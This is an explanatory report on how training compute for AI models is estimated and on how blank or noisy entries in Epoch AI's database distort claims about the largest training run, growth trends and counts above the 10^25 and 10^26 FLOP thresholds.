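# Right-censoring in frontier compute estimates: how missing figures for the newest AI models distort record and trend claims

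## How training compute is counted, estimated and left blank

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out in training an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Totals for large models run past twenty-five digits, so people write them as powers of ten: 10^26 FLOP is a hundred septillion operations. (FLOP/s, with the "per second", is a different thing, the speed of a chip.)

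Training compute figures matter mainly because they help explain where progress in AI comes from. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) separates two sources of progress, more computing power and better ways of using it. Unlike better methods, more computing power requires chip factories, grid connections and power plants, which can take years to build. To judge whether the present pace can last, it helps to know how much each source has contributed lately, and that requires compute figures for the newest models. Governments also set compute thresholds above which a model gets extra scrutiny.

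The website Our World in Data publishes a chart of training compute since 1950, with one dot per model, using a database kept by the research nonprofit Epoch AI. In early December 2026 the highest dot was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is the largest training run for which the public has a figure, but it may not be the largest so far. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) includes a timeline of the leading models, and almost none of those from the past year has even a crude estimate, so most of them have no dot on the chart. The seven highest dots belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic, OpenAI's biggest competitor, is not among them, and nobody can tell from the chart alone whether Anthropic trains smaller models or its figures are missing.

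### Getting from a training run to a number

According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a training compute figure in the database can come from the developer's own report, a count of operations, the hardware, the cost or benchmark scores.

Training compute is easiest to record when the developer publishes the total. Inflection AI gave a figure of 10^25 FLOP when it announced Inflection-2, and Epoch AI entered that number.

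Where a developer instead gives the size of the model and the amount of training data, anybody can count the operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much, so another four. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of the database, arrives in this way at the usual rule:

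training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer goes through the data more than once, each pass counts again.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a good worked example because the company published both inputs. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters (here 49 billion) to process each token. The formula uses the 49 billion figure because idle parameters do no arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports 33 trillion tokens of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Multiplying 6 by 49 billion by 33 trillion gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 33 times too high.

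The other main method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, the chip's peak speed, and the utilisation, which is the share of that peak the run achieved. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, applies both methods to Meta's Llama 2-70B. Meta reported 1,720,320 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, whose peak is about 312 trillion operations a second; at 40% utilisation that comes to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting operations gives 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens, or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 9% higher. The two methods probably seldom agree much more closely than this, since Epoch AI picked Llama 2-70B as one of its best-documented models.

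Utilisation is usually the least certain input. Epoch AI takes 30–50% as typical for large runs, but it often has to guess the figure, so it prefers to count operations where it can. For its image model ImageGPT, OpenAI disclosed only "roughly 2500 V100-days" of chip time. Epoch AI had to assume the number format and a 30% utilisation to reach an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Developers who measured their own utilisation have found values well outside the typical range. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a fairly small open model, gives 21% for pretraining and 8% for one of the later stages. *Thomson* (2026), a report whose compute section follows the European Union's accounting methods, gives 85% for a stage of further pretraining on long sequences. Thomson's developers applied utilisation values from the smaller of their two models to the larger one, which made the total 2.2 times as high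 as it would have been at a flat 30%.

Dividing a model's training cost by the hourly rental price of a chip gives an estimate of chip-hours. This method can be tested on EngGPT2, because its developers published everything. They put the cost at €500,000 and the price at €2 per chip-hour, which gives 250,000 chip-hours. A person who knew only that and the type of chip, and who assumed 30% utilisation, would estimate 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about 50% higher than the developers' own stage-by-stage total of 5.7 × 10^22. That is reasonably close for so little information, but the inputs for the industry's leading models are much vaguer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had comments from Anthropic that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI converted these into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and the entry in the table is 3.4 × 10^25.

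When all of these fail, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. This method has its own problems, which are discussed below with the counts of large models.

The formulas for estimating training compute often fail because their inputs are missing. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, the database has a parameter count for 64% of models, the number of chips for 23%, the training time for 15%, and a measured utilisation for about 2%.

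### How far off an estimate may be

Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to nearly every entry. Each label stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges are multiplicative, so "±3x" means from a third of the recorded figure to three times it.

| Label | 90% interval | Typical basis | What an entry of 10^26 FLOP then means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | ±3x | Specific technical details from a reliable source | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
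| Likely | ±10x | A detailed leak, an engineer's remark on a podcast, the size of a known data centre | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| Speculative | ±31x | Models of similar capability, or plausible ranges for hardware and time | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 |

The narrowest band looks about wide enough for the errors it has to cover. If an estimator assumes 30% utilisation and the true figure is 85%, the estimate is off by a factor of 2.8, which is just inside the band. A missing number format can cause a larger error, because a chip's peak speed depends on the format. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it for a week on a single chip and did not report the precision of the arithmetic. Epoch AI reckons that this alone could change the estimate fourfold, which is enough to push an entry down to "likely".

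The band for speculative estimates spans nearly a factor of a thousand from bottom to top. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example because its figure rests on secondhand reports of how long OpenAI trained it and on what. Bachler's warning that estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more refers to this widest band, not to the typical error. A label describes the least certain of three fields (compute, parameters and size of the training data). That is usually compute, but occasionally a compute figure is more reliable than its label suggests.

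### What the database has and what it lacks

When Our World in Data retrieved the data on 26 November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking over 3,700 models. Epoch AI's own documentation has 3,731, of which 1,429, or 38%, have a training compute figure. Many of the others are obscure, and a missing figure for them does little harm. The more telling number concerns the models that Epoch AI marks as notable. Our World in Data counted 1,102 of those at the start of December, about half of them without a figure. (Epoch AI's documentation has 1,128 notable models. The likeliest reason for the mismatch is that the two counts come from different days.)

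A model becomes notable by meeting any one of several tests, which Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists:

- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognised benchmark
- more than 5,000 citations
- more than a million monthly users
- a training cost above $1 million, or above 1% of the most expensive model to date if that is higher
- historical significance, or comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

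Most of these have nothing to do with knowing the compute, so a model can easily be both notable and blank.

Most of the newest leading models are already in Epoch AI's database, but their training compute is left blank. Slow data entry explains little of this gap, because Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days and lets only lesser ones wait for months. Its chart includes only models with a compute estimate, so readers can't tell from the chart that others are missing.

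Some entries have only a probable lower bound. Epoch AI judged from the models' performance and their developers' hardware that GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others, probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but it gave no point estimates. Statisticians call a value right-censored when they know only that it lies above some threshold. A plot of point estimates leaves out these values as well as the blank entries.

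The accounts differ slightly on how concentrated the blanks are among the leading models. Ritchie writes that the missing dots are predominantly frontier models, while Our World in Data says only that "many" of them are among the newest leading ones. The second wording is safer, because half of 1,102 is around 550 models, spread over seven decades, and there have been far fewer leading models than that. Ritchie's timeline is stronger evidence, because it starts from the leading models and shows which of them have figures. None has a total reported by its developer. Epoch AI has at least an estimate for most of the older ones, but almost none for those from the past year.

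The word "frontier" has two meanings here. In ordinary use, and in Ritchie's, it means the most capable models of the day. Epoch AI's database instead flags a model as "frontier" if it was in the top five by training compute when it was released (Epoch AI's explorer page gives the cutoff as the top ten), and 138 models have this flag. A model with no compute figure can hardly qualify, so a statistic about "frontier models" in the compute sense may leave out many of the models that most people would call the frontier.

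### Why developers keep the figure back

Leading developers know their training compute totals. Ritchie points out that they need them for regulatory reporting and could publish them the same day. Keeping them private is a choice. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the training compute along with the model's size, hardware and data. *OpenAI*, a scorecard of the company's disclosures from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), quotes the company as citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

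The competitive reason is easy to believe. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went into the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest went on finding out what works, and a rival who learns that from the leader can avoid a good part of the spending. A compute total reveals only a little of this knowledge, though a rival could learn from it roughly what scale of training succeeded. The safety reason is harder to see for a total alone, which doesn't explain how to build a model.

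Developers of open models, who let anyone download the finished parameters, are not much better at disclosing total training compute. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 open releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria from an established transparency index. Only two releases met the criterion for the compute of the final training run. Disclosure is not improving from one version to the next, either. In 24 comparisons between neighbouring releases of a family, the newer one scored lower in 11 cases and higher in six. On the compute criteria, the audit found ten losses and six gains. OLMo 3, from one of the most open families, lost the credit that OLMo 2 had earned for final training compute.

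This is less of a problem than the missing figures for closed models. The criterion is strict, and some reports failed it even though they gave chip-hours or a compute budget. More importantly, 37 of the 41 releases met the criterion for the size of the training data, and anyone can count the parameters of a model they have downloaded. An outsider can estimate the training compute by multiplication from those two numbers, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Outsiders typically have neither number for a closed model, which is why the missing estimates are concentrated among closed models.

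### Why two honest figures can differ

If every developer published a total tomorrow, the totals would still not all measure the same thing.

Sources differ in what they count as an operation. Chips can calculate with long, precise numbers or with shorter, less precise ones, which are faster to process. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. When DeepSeek-AI compares how much arithmetic its models need in use, it converts all operations to their eight-bit equivalent. A developer that did the same for training would report a different total for the same run. Many chips also fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step, which Epoch AI counts as two operations and some sources count as one, so their totals can differ by a factor of two.

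A bigger question is which stages of training to count. After pretraining comes post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour and skills, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good attempts. According to Epoch AI, in a joint article with Google DeepMind staff, pretraining made up 90–99% of the total when EU officials drafted the AI Act, so leaving out the rest made little difference. The omission now matters more. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model.

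Reinforcement learning also uses more compute per token than the factor of six suggests. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) breaks one common set-up into three steps. The model generates an attempt (one forward pass), a reference copy scores it (another forward pass), and then the ordinary training step follows. Each forward pass takes two operations per parameter and the training step takes six, for a total of about ten operations per parameter for each token.

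The 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP worked out above for DeepSeek-V4-Pro covers only pretraining. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, each with its own reinforcement learning, and trained a single model to imitate them all. If this later training used about 3% as much compute as pretraining, the total would exceed 10^25 FLOP, the threshold the AI Act uses. DeepSeek has given no compute figure for the later training, so it is unclear whether the model belongs in a count of models above that threshold.

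Some of the compute behind a new model is used by other models. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and the student's own run may need little compute only because the teacher's used a lot. Developers also use existing models to write training text. For Microsoft's phi-4, Epoch AI estimates that generating this synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, and calls this an extreme case. The AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic data towards the total. President Biden's US executive order, which is no longer in force, did not, and neither does Epoch AI, which counts only pretraining and post-training.

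Even a careful compute estimate leaves some work out. *It's All Training* (2026), on a training corpus made entirely by language models, reports 16,044 chip-hours, of which 6,145 went into producing the final corpus and the rest into development. Its estimate of 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP covers only the 6,145. At the same utilisation, the full 16,044 would come to about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Both figures exclude 81,264 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote material for training the smaller models that then produced the corpus. The researchers listed the calls but could hardly convert them into FLOP, because that would require details of Gemini that are not public.

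Continued pretraining raises a similar problem. Thomson's developers trained an existing model further, and the 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP they report for the larger version corresponds to about 88,000 chip-hours of their own training stages. Under Epoch AI's rule, a total should also include the compute used to pretrain any base model. The developers' figure and the database's figure could therefore differ several-fold even if both are correct.

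The same rule affects what counts as one run. Developers often release several models built on one base, and Epoch AI does not count these variants separately when it lists models above 10^25 FLOP. When a model family includes several sizes or training snapshots, it prefers the version that used the most compute. These conventions are sensible for a list of large runs, but they mean that new models can outnumber new large runs. A developer that spends a year post-training the same base may release several leading models and add only one large run to the count.

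## What blank entries do to a record and to a growth rate

A right-censored value is one known to lie above some bound. Most blanks in the compute data probably come with no such bound, though many belong to large new models. Calling every blank right-censored assumes that the missing runs are big, when their size is what a reader of the chart wants to find out.

### Four kinds of gap

*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) defines censoring as knowing that an event happened but not precisely when. A right-censored event is known only to have happened after a given time, a left-censored event before a given time, and an interval-censored event between two given times. These definitions apply equally well to amounts of compute.

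GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are right-censored in this sense because Epoch AI gives only a probable lower bound of 10^25 FLOP for them. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* uses a similar bound of 10^23 FLOP, since a list of known figures alone would have left out models such as Claude 3 and Sora. These bounds are less certain than those in textbooks, where the analyst is sure of the bound. A low bound also does little to narrow the estimate, because a model above 10^25 FLOP could have used two or two hundred times that amount.

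If a developer states that a model used "under 10^26 FLOP", the model's compute is left-censored. This bound rules the model out as the record holder, because the database already contains larger runs. It is less useful for estimating a growth rate, which depends on how far below 10^26 FLOP the model's compute was.

The compute figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is interval-censored, because Epoch AI could only work out a range from the model's cost. The database gives a single value close to the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Charniga and colleagues advise against replacing intervals with their midpoints, because this may bias later calculations. One midpoint among hundreds of entries probably does little harm.

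Other blanks are temporary and will be filled later. Suppose six models came out a year ago. Three got compute estimates after two, three and four months, and the other three still have none. The known delays average three months, but the true average must be at least seven and a half, because the other three models have already waited twelve months each. The three-month average is too low because of right truncation, which means that it excludes long delays that have not ended yet.

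Charniga and colleagues warn against confusing right truncation with right censoring. In right censoring, the unfinished case stays in the data with a note that its delay exceeds twelve months. They add that discarding right-censored cases in effect truncates the data. Epoch AI's database keeps a row for a model without a compute figure, so the delay is right-censored there. Our World in Data's chart omits that model, so anyone who measured delays from the chart would be working with truncated data. Truncation can cause large errors. For COVID-19 in early 2020, the estimated mean incubation period was 3.49 days without a correction for truncation and 4.69 days with one.

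Epidemiologists correct recent case counts by "nowcasting". They use past reporting delays to estimate how many cases have occurred but not yet been reported, as *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* explains. This could work for compute if the delays were stable, but they may not be. A reporting delay would explain why the entries for the newest leading models are mostly blank, but so would a lasting drop in how much developers reveal, in which case many of those entries would stay blank.

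A plain missing value has no bound, and there is no particular reason to expect a figure later. This is probably the most common kind of gap in the database, and the rest of this section is mostly about it.

### The largest recorded run

If every recorded figure were exact, blanks could make the record too low but never too high, because deleting values from a list can only lower its maximum or leave it unchanged.

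In *Accounting for missing data when modelling block maxima*, Simpson and Northrop (2025) tested how randomly deleting values affects estimates of the maximum. They simulated 50 blocks of 365 values, like 50 years of daily readings, and fitted the standard distribution for maxima to the largest value in each block. Then they deleted half of all the values at random and fitted it again. The location of the distribution, roughly a typical maximum, fell from 5.87 to 5.12. If the values were natural logarithms of compute, the typical record would have roughly halved.

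That loss is modest, given that half the data are missing. If each run has an even chance of being blank, the largest run stays in the record half the time, and the three largest are all missing only one time in eight. The loss is probably larger in the compute data, because large runs have grown over time and the blanks are concentrated among the newest leading models. Simpson and Northrop also propose a correction, but it assumes that whether a value is missing is unrelated to its size, so it is unsuitable for the compute record as it stands.

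Blank entries can make the record too low, but most figures for the leading models are estimates, and errors in these tend to make it too high. The run with the highest estimate probably ranks first partly because its estimate is too high. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when the estimates are right on average. In its example, three options have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average.

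For compute, the size of this effect depends on how precise the estimates are. For an entry that Epoch AI labels "likely" (±10x), one standard deviation is about a factor of four if the errors are normal on a logarithmic scale. If three runs of equal size all have this label, the highest estimate would typically be 3.3 times the true value. With the "confident" label (±3x), it would be 1.8 times the true value.

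The overestimate shrinks when the runs' true sizes differ. Smith and Winkler's corrected simulation results, published in 2007, give an average overestimate of 0.54 standard deviations when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. For three runs that are each twice the size of the one before, this puts the top entry about 1.4 times too high with "confident" labels and 2.8 times with "likely" ones. With "likely" labels, the top entry is the largest run only a little more than half the time.

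So far we have compared the top estimate with the true size of the same run. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on picking the best treatment from noisy experiments, distinguishes this from comparing the top estimate with the best true value among all the candidates. A claim about the compute record needs the second comparison, which has a smaller error. In the "likely" case, the top estimate is about 1.9 times the true size of the largest recorded run, but 2.8 times the true size of the run it belongs to. A claim that the largest run so far used a given amount of compute is therefore somewhat safer than a claim that a particular model used that amount.

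The overestimate grows with the number of contenders. For equally good contenders, Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives it as the size of the error multiplied by the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one for each contender. For ten equal runs with "likely" labels, that is a factor of almost nine. All these factors apply only if the errors in the estimates are independent. If Epoch AI assumed the same overly high utilisation for every run, every estimate would be too high by the same factor, but their order would not change.

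Blanks therefore tend to make the recorded maximum too low, while noise tends to make it too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Suppose noise inflates the recorded maximum by 1.9 times. If the largest run is missing and is eight times the true size of any recorded run, the recorded maximum is still about four times too low. If no larger run is missing, it is 1.9 times too high.

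### Why the reason for a blank matters

For a growth rate, the reason why figures are missing can matter more than how many are missing. Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, set out the usual three categories, which are easy to translate to compute:

- *Missing completely at random*: the blanks differ in no systematic way from the recorded values. A software fault that wiped compute figures from random rows would do this.
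- *Missing at random*: the blanks may differ from the recorded values, but other recorded information explains the difference. New models might more often be blank and also be larger, while among models released at the same time the large ones were no more likely to be blank than the small ones.
- *Missing not at random*: a difference remains even after taking the recorded information into account. This would happen if, among models released in the same month, developers kept quiet about their biggest runs.

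The name "missing at random" is unfortunate because the blanks in that category can follow a strict pattern. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) trace the term to a 1976 paper by Rubin and find that statisticians have since used it for at least two different conditions. They also report a more exact name, "covariate-dependent" missing completely at random, for the special case in which the blanks depend only on something like the release date.

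Analysts usually estimate growth by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. Hughes and colleagues summarise when such a fit stays unbiased if the analyst ignores incomplete rows. The slope is right on average if blanks depend only on the predictor, here the date, but generally wrong if they depend on the outcome, here the compute. The line describes typical compute at each date, so leaving out many models from one date doesn't bias the slope as long as the remaining models are typical of that date, which they aren't if the models with the most compute are left out.

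Hughes and colleagues point out that an analyst can use recorded values to rule out "missing completely at random", for instance by finding that newer models are blank more often, but cannot use them to tell "missing at random" from "missing not at random". Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, conclude that an analyst who assumes "missing at random" must justify that assumption by explaining how the blanks arise. For compute, this means looking for ways a training run's size could affect whether its compute figure becomes public, other than through variables the database records.

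Several plausible effects link the size of a training run to whether its compute figure is missing, and they don't all work in the same direction. A company that has just trained an enormous model may want to boast about it, or may prefer silence for competitive reasons. Very large runs need very large data centres, which outsiders can find and measure, so they may be easier to estimate than modest ones. A company that got a strong model out of a small run may also keep quiet, because the low figure would reveal how good its methods have become. These effects are unlikely to all be zero, so it is safer to start by assuming that figures are not missing at random, without assuming a direction.

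Adjusting for the developer, which the database records, might help because a few companies both train the largest models and disclose the least. An analyst could in principle compare each company's blank entries with its recorded runs. However, Mathur and colleagues' results also require that complete cases have some chance of occurring at every combination of values. If a company stops releasing usable details altogether, it has no recent recorded runs for comparison, and adjusting for the developer can only extrapolate from its older ones.

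### Eight invented runs

An invented example shows both errors. Eight large training runs take place half a year apart, and the first uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP. In Worlds A and B, each later run uses twice as much compute as the one before, so compute grows fourfold a year and reaches 2.56 × 10^27 FLOP in the eighth run. In World C, the doubling stops after the fifth run, which uses 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the last three runs use only 10^26 FLOP each. The available figures are exact, so neither error comes from noise.

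| | Last three runs in truth | What the database has for that period | Recorded maximum | True maximum | Fitted growth per year | True growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | Keep doubling | Nothing | 3.2 × 10^26 | 2.56 × 10^27 | 4x | 4x |
| World B | Keep doubling | Three rivals, each a quarter the size of the missing run | 6.4 × 10^26 | 2.56 × 10^27 | 2.4x | 4x |
| World C | 10^26 each | Nothing | 3.2 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 4x | 1.5x |

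In World A the recorded maximum is eight times too low, but the growth rate is right because the five remaining points lie on the same line as the three missing ones. The growth rate is less precise, however. If the figures were estimates with the "confident" label and independent errors, the 90% range for growth would be about 2.9x to 5.6x a year with all eight runs. With only the first five it would be about 2x to 8x, mainly because they cover two years instead of three and a half.

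In World B the database still lacks the three largest runs but has smaller runs by rivals from the same dates, at 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP. It is simplest to count in doublings above the first run. The recorded values are then 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4 and 5, at half-year steps numbered 0 to 7. The slope of the best-fitting line is

Σ(t − 3.5)y / Σ(t − 3.5)² = 27/42 ≈ 0.64 doublings per half-year,

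where t is the number of the step and y the number of doublings. That makes 1.29 doublings a year, or growth of 2.4x. The extra data have made the record better, since it is now four times too low and not eight, but they have made the trend much worse.

Part of that fall comes from the choice of which runs to count. The same kind of line fitted to all eleven runs, including the leaders missing from the database, would give 3.1x a year. To recover 4x, an analyst would have to keep only the largest run at each date, which requires the missing figures. Epoch AI's compute-based "frontier" label doesn't solve this, because smaller models can receive the label when the leaders have no figures.

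A careful reader might still catch the mistake in World B. The last three recorded points double every half-year like the first five, but start from a lower level, which suggests that the sample has changed. This clue would be easy to miss in real estimates, because a drop to a quarter of the expected size is well within the error of a "likely" figure.

In World C, by contrast, the five visible runs give the correct record but overstate growth. No run was larger than 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. In doublings above the first run, the true values are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and then 2.32 three times. The slope across all eight runs is 12.4/42, or about 0.30 doublings per half-year, which gives growth of 1.5x a year. The visible five still give 4x. A straight line is a poor summary of compute that rose sixteenfold and then dropped by two-thirds, but the full data would not support a report of fourfold growth.

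Worlds A and C produce the same database, with five figures on a perfect line followed by three blanks. Nobody can tell from that database alone whether the record is eight times too low or exactly right, or whether growth is still fourfold or ended more than a year ago. Counting the blanks or checking how well the line fits doesn't help.

Knowing why the figures are missing may not help either. Suppose all developers in both worlds stopped publishing after the second year, whatever the size of their runs. The blanks then depend only on the date, so by Hughes and colleagues' rule the missing figures should not bias the slope. But that rule holds only if one straight line describes the whole period. This is true in World A and false in World C, and there are no recorded runs from the last three dates to test it.

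*Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data* (Verbeke, Molenberghs and Beunckens, 2008) discusses a real example of this problem, a survey that the Slovenian government ran a month before the country's plebiscite on independence. Some people did not answer every question. Four models of the non-response fitted the answers equally well, but their estimates of the share of the population who would turn out and vote yes ranged from 74% to 87%. The actual share was 88.5%. Analyses that assumed the answers were missing at random came closest, at 88% and 89%, but nobody could have known that from the survey data alone.

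The Slovenian analysts could put limits on their result, because counting every doubtful answer as a no gave 69% and counting every one as a yes gave 90.5%. For a training run with a blank compute entry, the data provide no upper limit, so one has to come from outside, for example from how many chips the developer had. A note that the last three runs each took "over 10^25 FLOP" would not separate Worlds A and C, because it is true in both. A reliable report that the eighth run took more than 10^27 FLOP would rule out World C, and a reliable report that it took less would rule out World A.

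## Counts of models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

A count of models above 10^25 FLOP can include a model described only as taking "over 10^25 FLOP", although that description adds little to a record or a growth rate. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Eight have no compute figure: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Sora, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch AI counts them because it is fairly sure they are above the threshold.

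The list is undated, but its newest models came out in spring 2025 and its discussion of image generators is "as of mid-2025", so it is about a year and a half old. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites two earlier totals from Epoch AI: 24 models at the end of 2024 and 30 in April 2025. There seems to be no newer public total. If the list had kept growing at the pace of early 2025, it would have about 60 models by now.

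### How Epoch AI drew up the list

Epoch AI reviewed all recent releases from seven developers with enough chips for a very large run (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance) and looked more briefly at others. It also searched leaderboards for language models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to be over the threshold. This search could miss a large run by a lesser-known developer if the resulting model was mediocre, as well as any run that nobody announced.

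GPT-4.1 is one of eight models on the list without a compute figure. It is included because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more chips by the time it came out. Sora and Veo 2 are included because they produced better video than Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly under 10^25 FLOP to train, and their developers had plenty of hardware.

Most of the eight models were probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A model's quality and its developer's chip supply are weak evidence of this in principle, because better methods can also improve a model and a company doesn't have to use all its chips on one run. But 10^25 FLOP was a low bar for OpenAI and Google by 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok-3, released in February of that year, is 46 times as high.

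Epoch AI names another 22 models that it believes are under 10^25 FLOP but can't confidently rule out being over. For some, the error range of the estimate includes the threshold, and for others there was too little information to make an estimate. If all 22 were over, the total would be 55.

The count of 33 is a best guess for disclosed models in mid-2025, not a lower bound, because some of the 33 may be under the threshold. It could be several too high or quite a few too low. Inflection AI said Inflection-2.5 took 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised this to 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 performs better than Inflection-2, for which Inflection AI reported 10^25. Four other estimates are between 1.1 and 1.2 × 10^25. If every estimate had the ±3x error of Epoch AI's "confident" label, three or four of the 25 models with figures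 would be under 10^25 FLOP. Only about one in six of the 22 doubtful models would need to be over the threshold to offset that.

The same list is far less useful for counting models above 10^26 FLOP. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have a figure that high, and the one for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Any of the eight models without a figure could also be over 10^26. Even if the other estimates were exact, the count could be anywhere from one to ten.

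### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

Seven of the figures on the list, including those for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, come from imputation, the method of inferring compute from benchmark scores. Two more figures rest partly on it. The method works because models trained with more compute tend to score higher, and it has four steps:

1. Collect scores on several benchmarks, both for models with known compute and for the models with blanks. Two common ones are MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.
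2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) to the scores of the models with known compute.
3. Use the curve backwards, to find how much compute goes with the score of a model whose compute is blank.
4. Take the median of the answers from all the benchmarks.

A standard form of the curve is

score = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the logarithm of compute, L and U are the lowest and highest scores the curve allows, m is the midpoint and k sets the steepness. Solving for x gives the estimate:

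x = m + (1/k) × ln((score − L) / (U − score))

When a score is close to U, the denominator U − score is very small, so one more correct answer can greatly change the estimate. The method therefore needs benchmarks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the models.

Compute estimates are sensitive to small differences in score even in the middle of the curve. Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rise about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. A model that scores three points higher than its compute predicts, through luck or a good prompt, would get an estimate 1.8 times too high. Taking the median over several benchmarks reduces this kind of error, but it can't remove an advantage that a model has on all of them.

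To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute, fitted the curves to the rest and estimated the compute of the omitted models. It did this twice for Llama 3 405B, leaving it out once alone and once together with the smaller models in its family.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
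| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B, alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is impressive for a method that uses no information about how the developer trained the model, but errors of this size can make a count wrong. The method put both models whose true compute was just under 10^25 FLOP, Qwen2.5 72B and the middle Llama 3, above that threshold.

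The test also includes only open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, none trained with more than 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI then applied the method to closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which may have better training techniques. It tried to allow for this by fitting the curves only to models that scored at least as well for their compute as the Llama 3 family.

If a developer is more efficient than those whose models were used to fit the curve, the estimate will be too high. A small run with excellent methods can score the same as a large run with ordinary ones, and imputation assigns both the same compute. This is a serious weakness if some companies don't disclose compute because their runs were small. Imputation would then fill in figures that are too large, and an analyst might take them as confirmation that compute was still growing.

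Later models have the same problem, because better methods let them reach a given performance with less compute. Epoch AI therefore made no estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models whose compute it had imputed. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. For a model released two years after those used to fit the curves, the imputed figure would be 3 to 28 times too high, so even the low end exceeds the imputation's average error.

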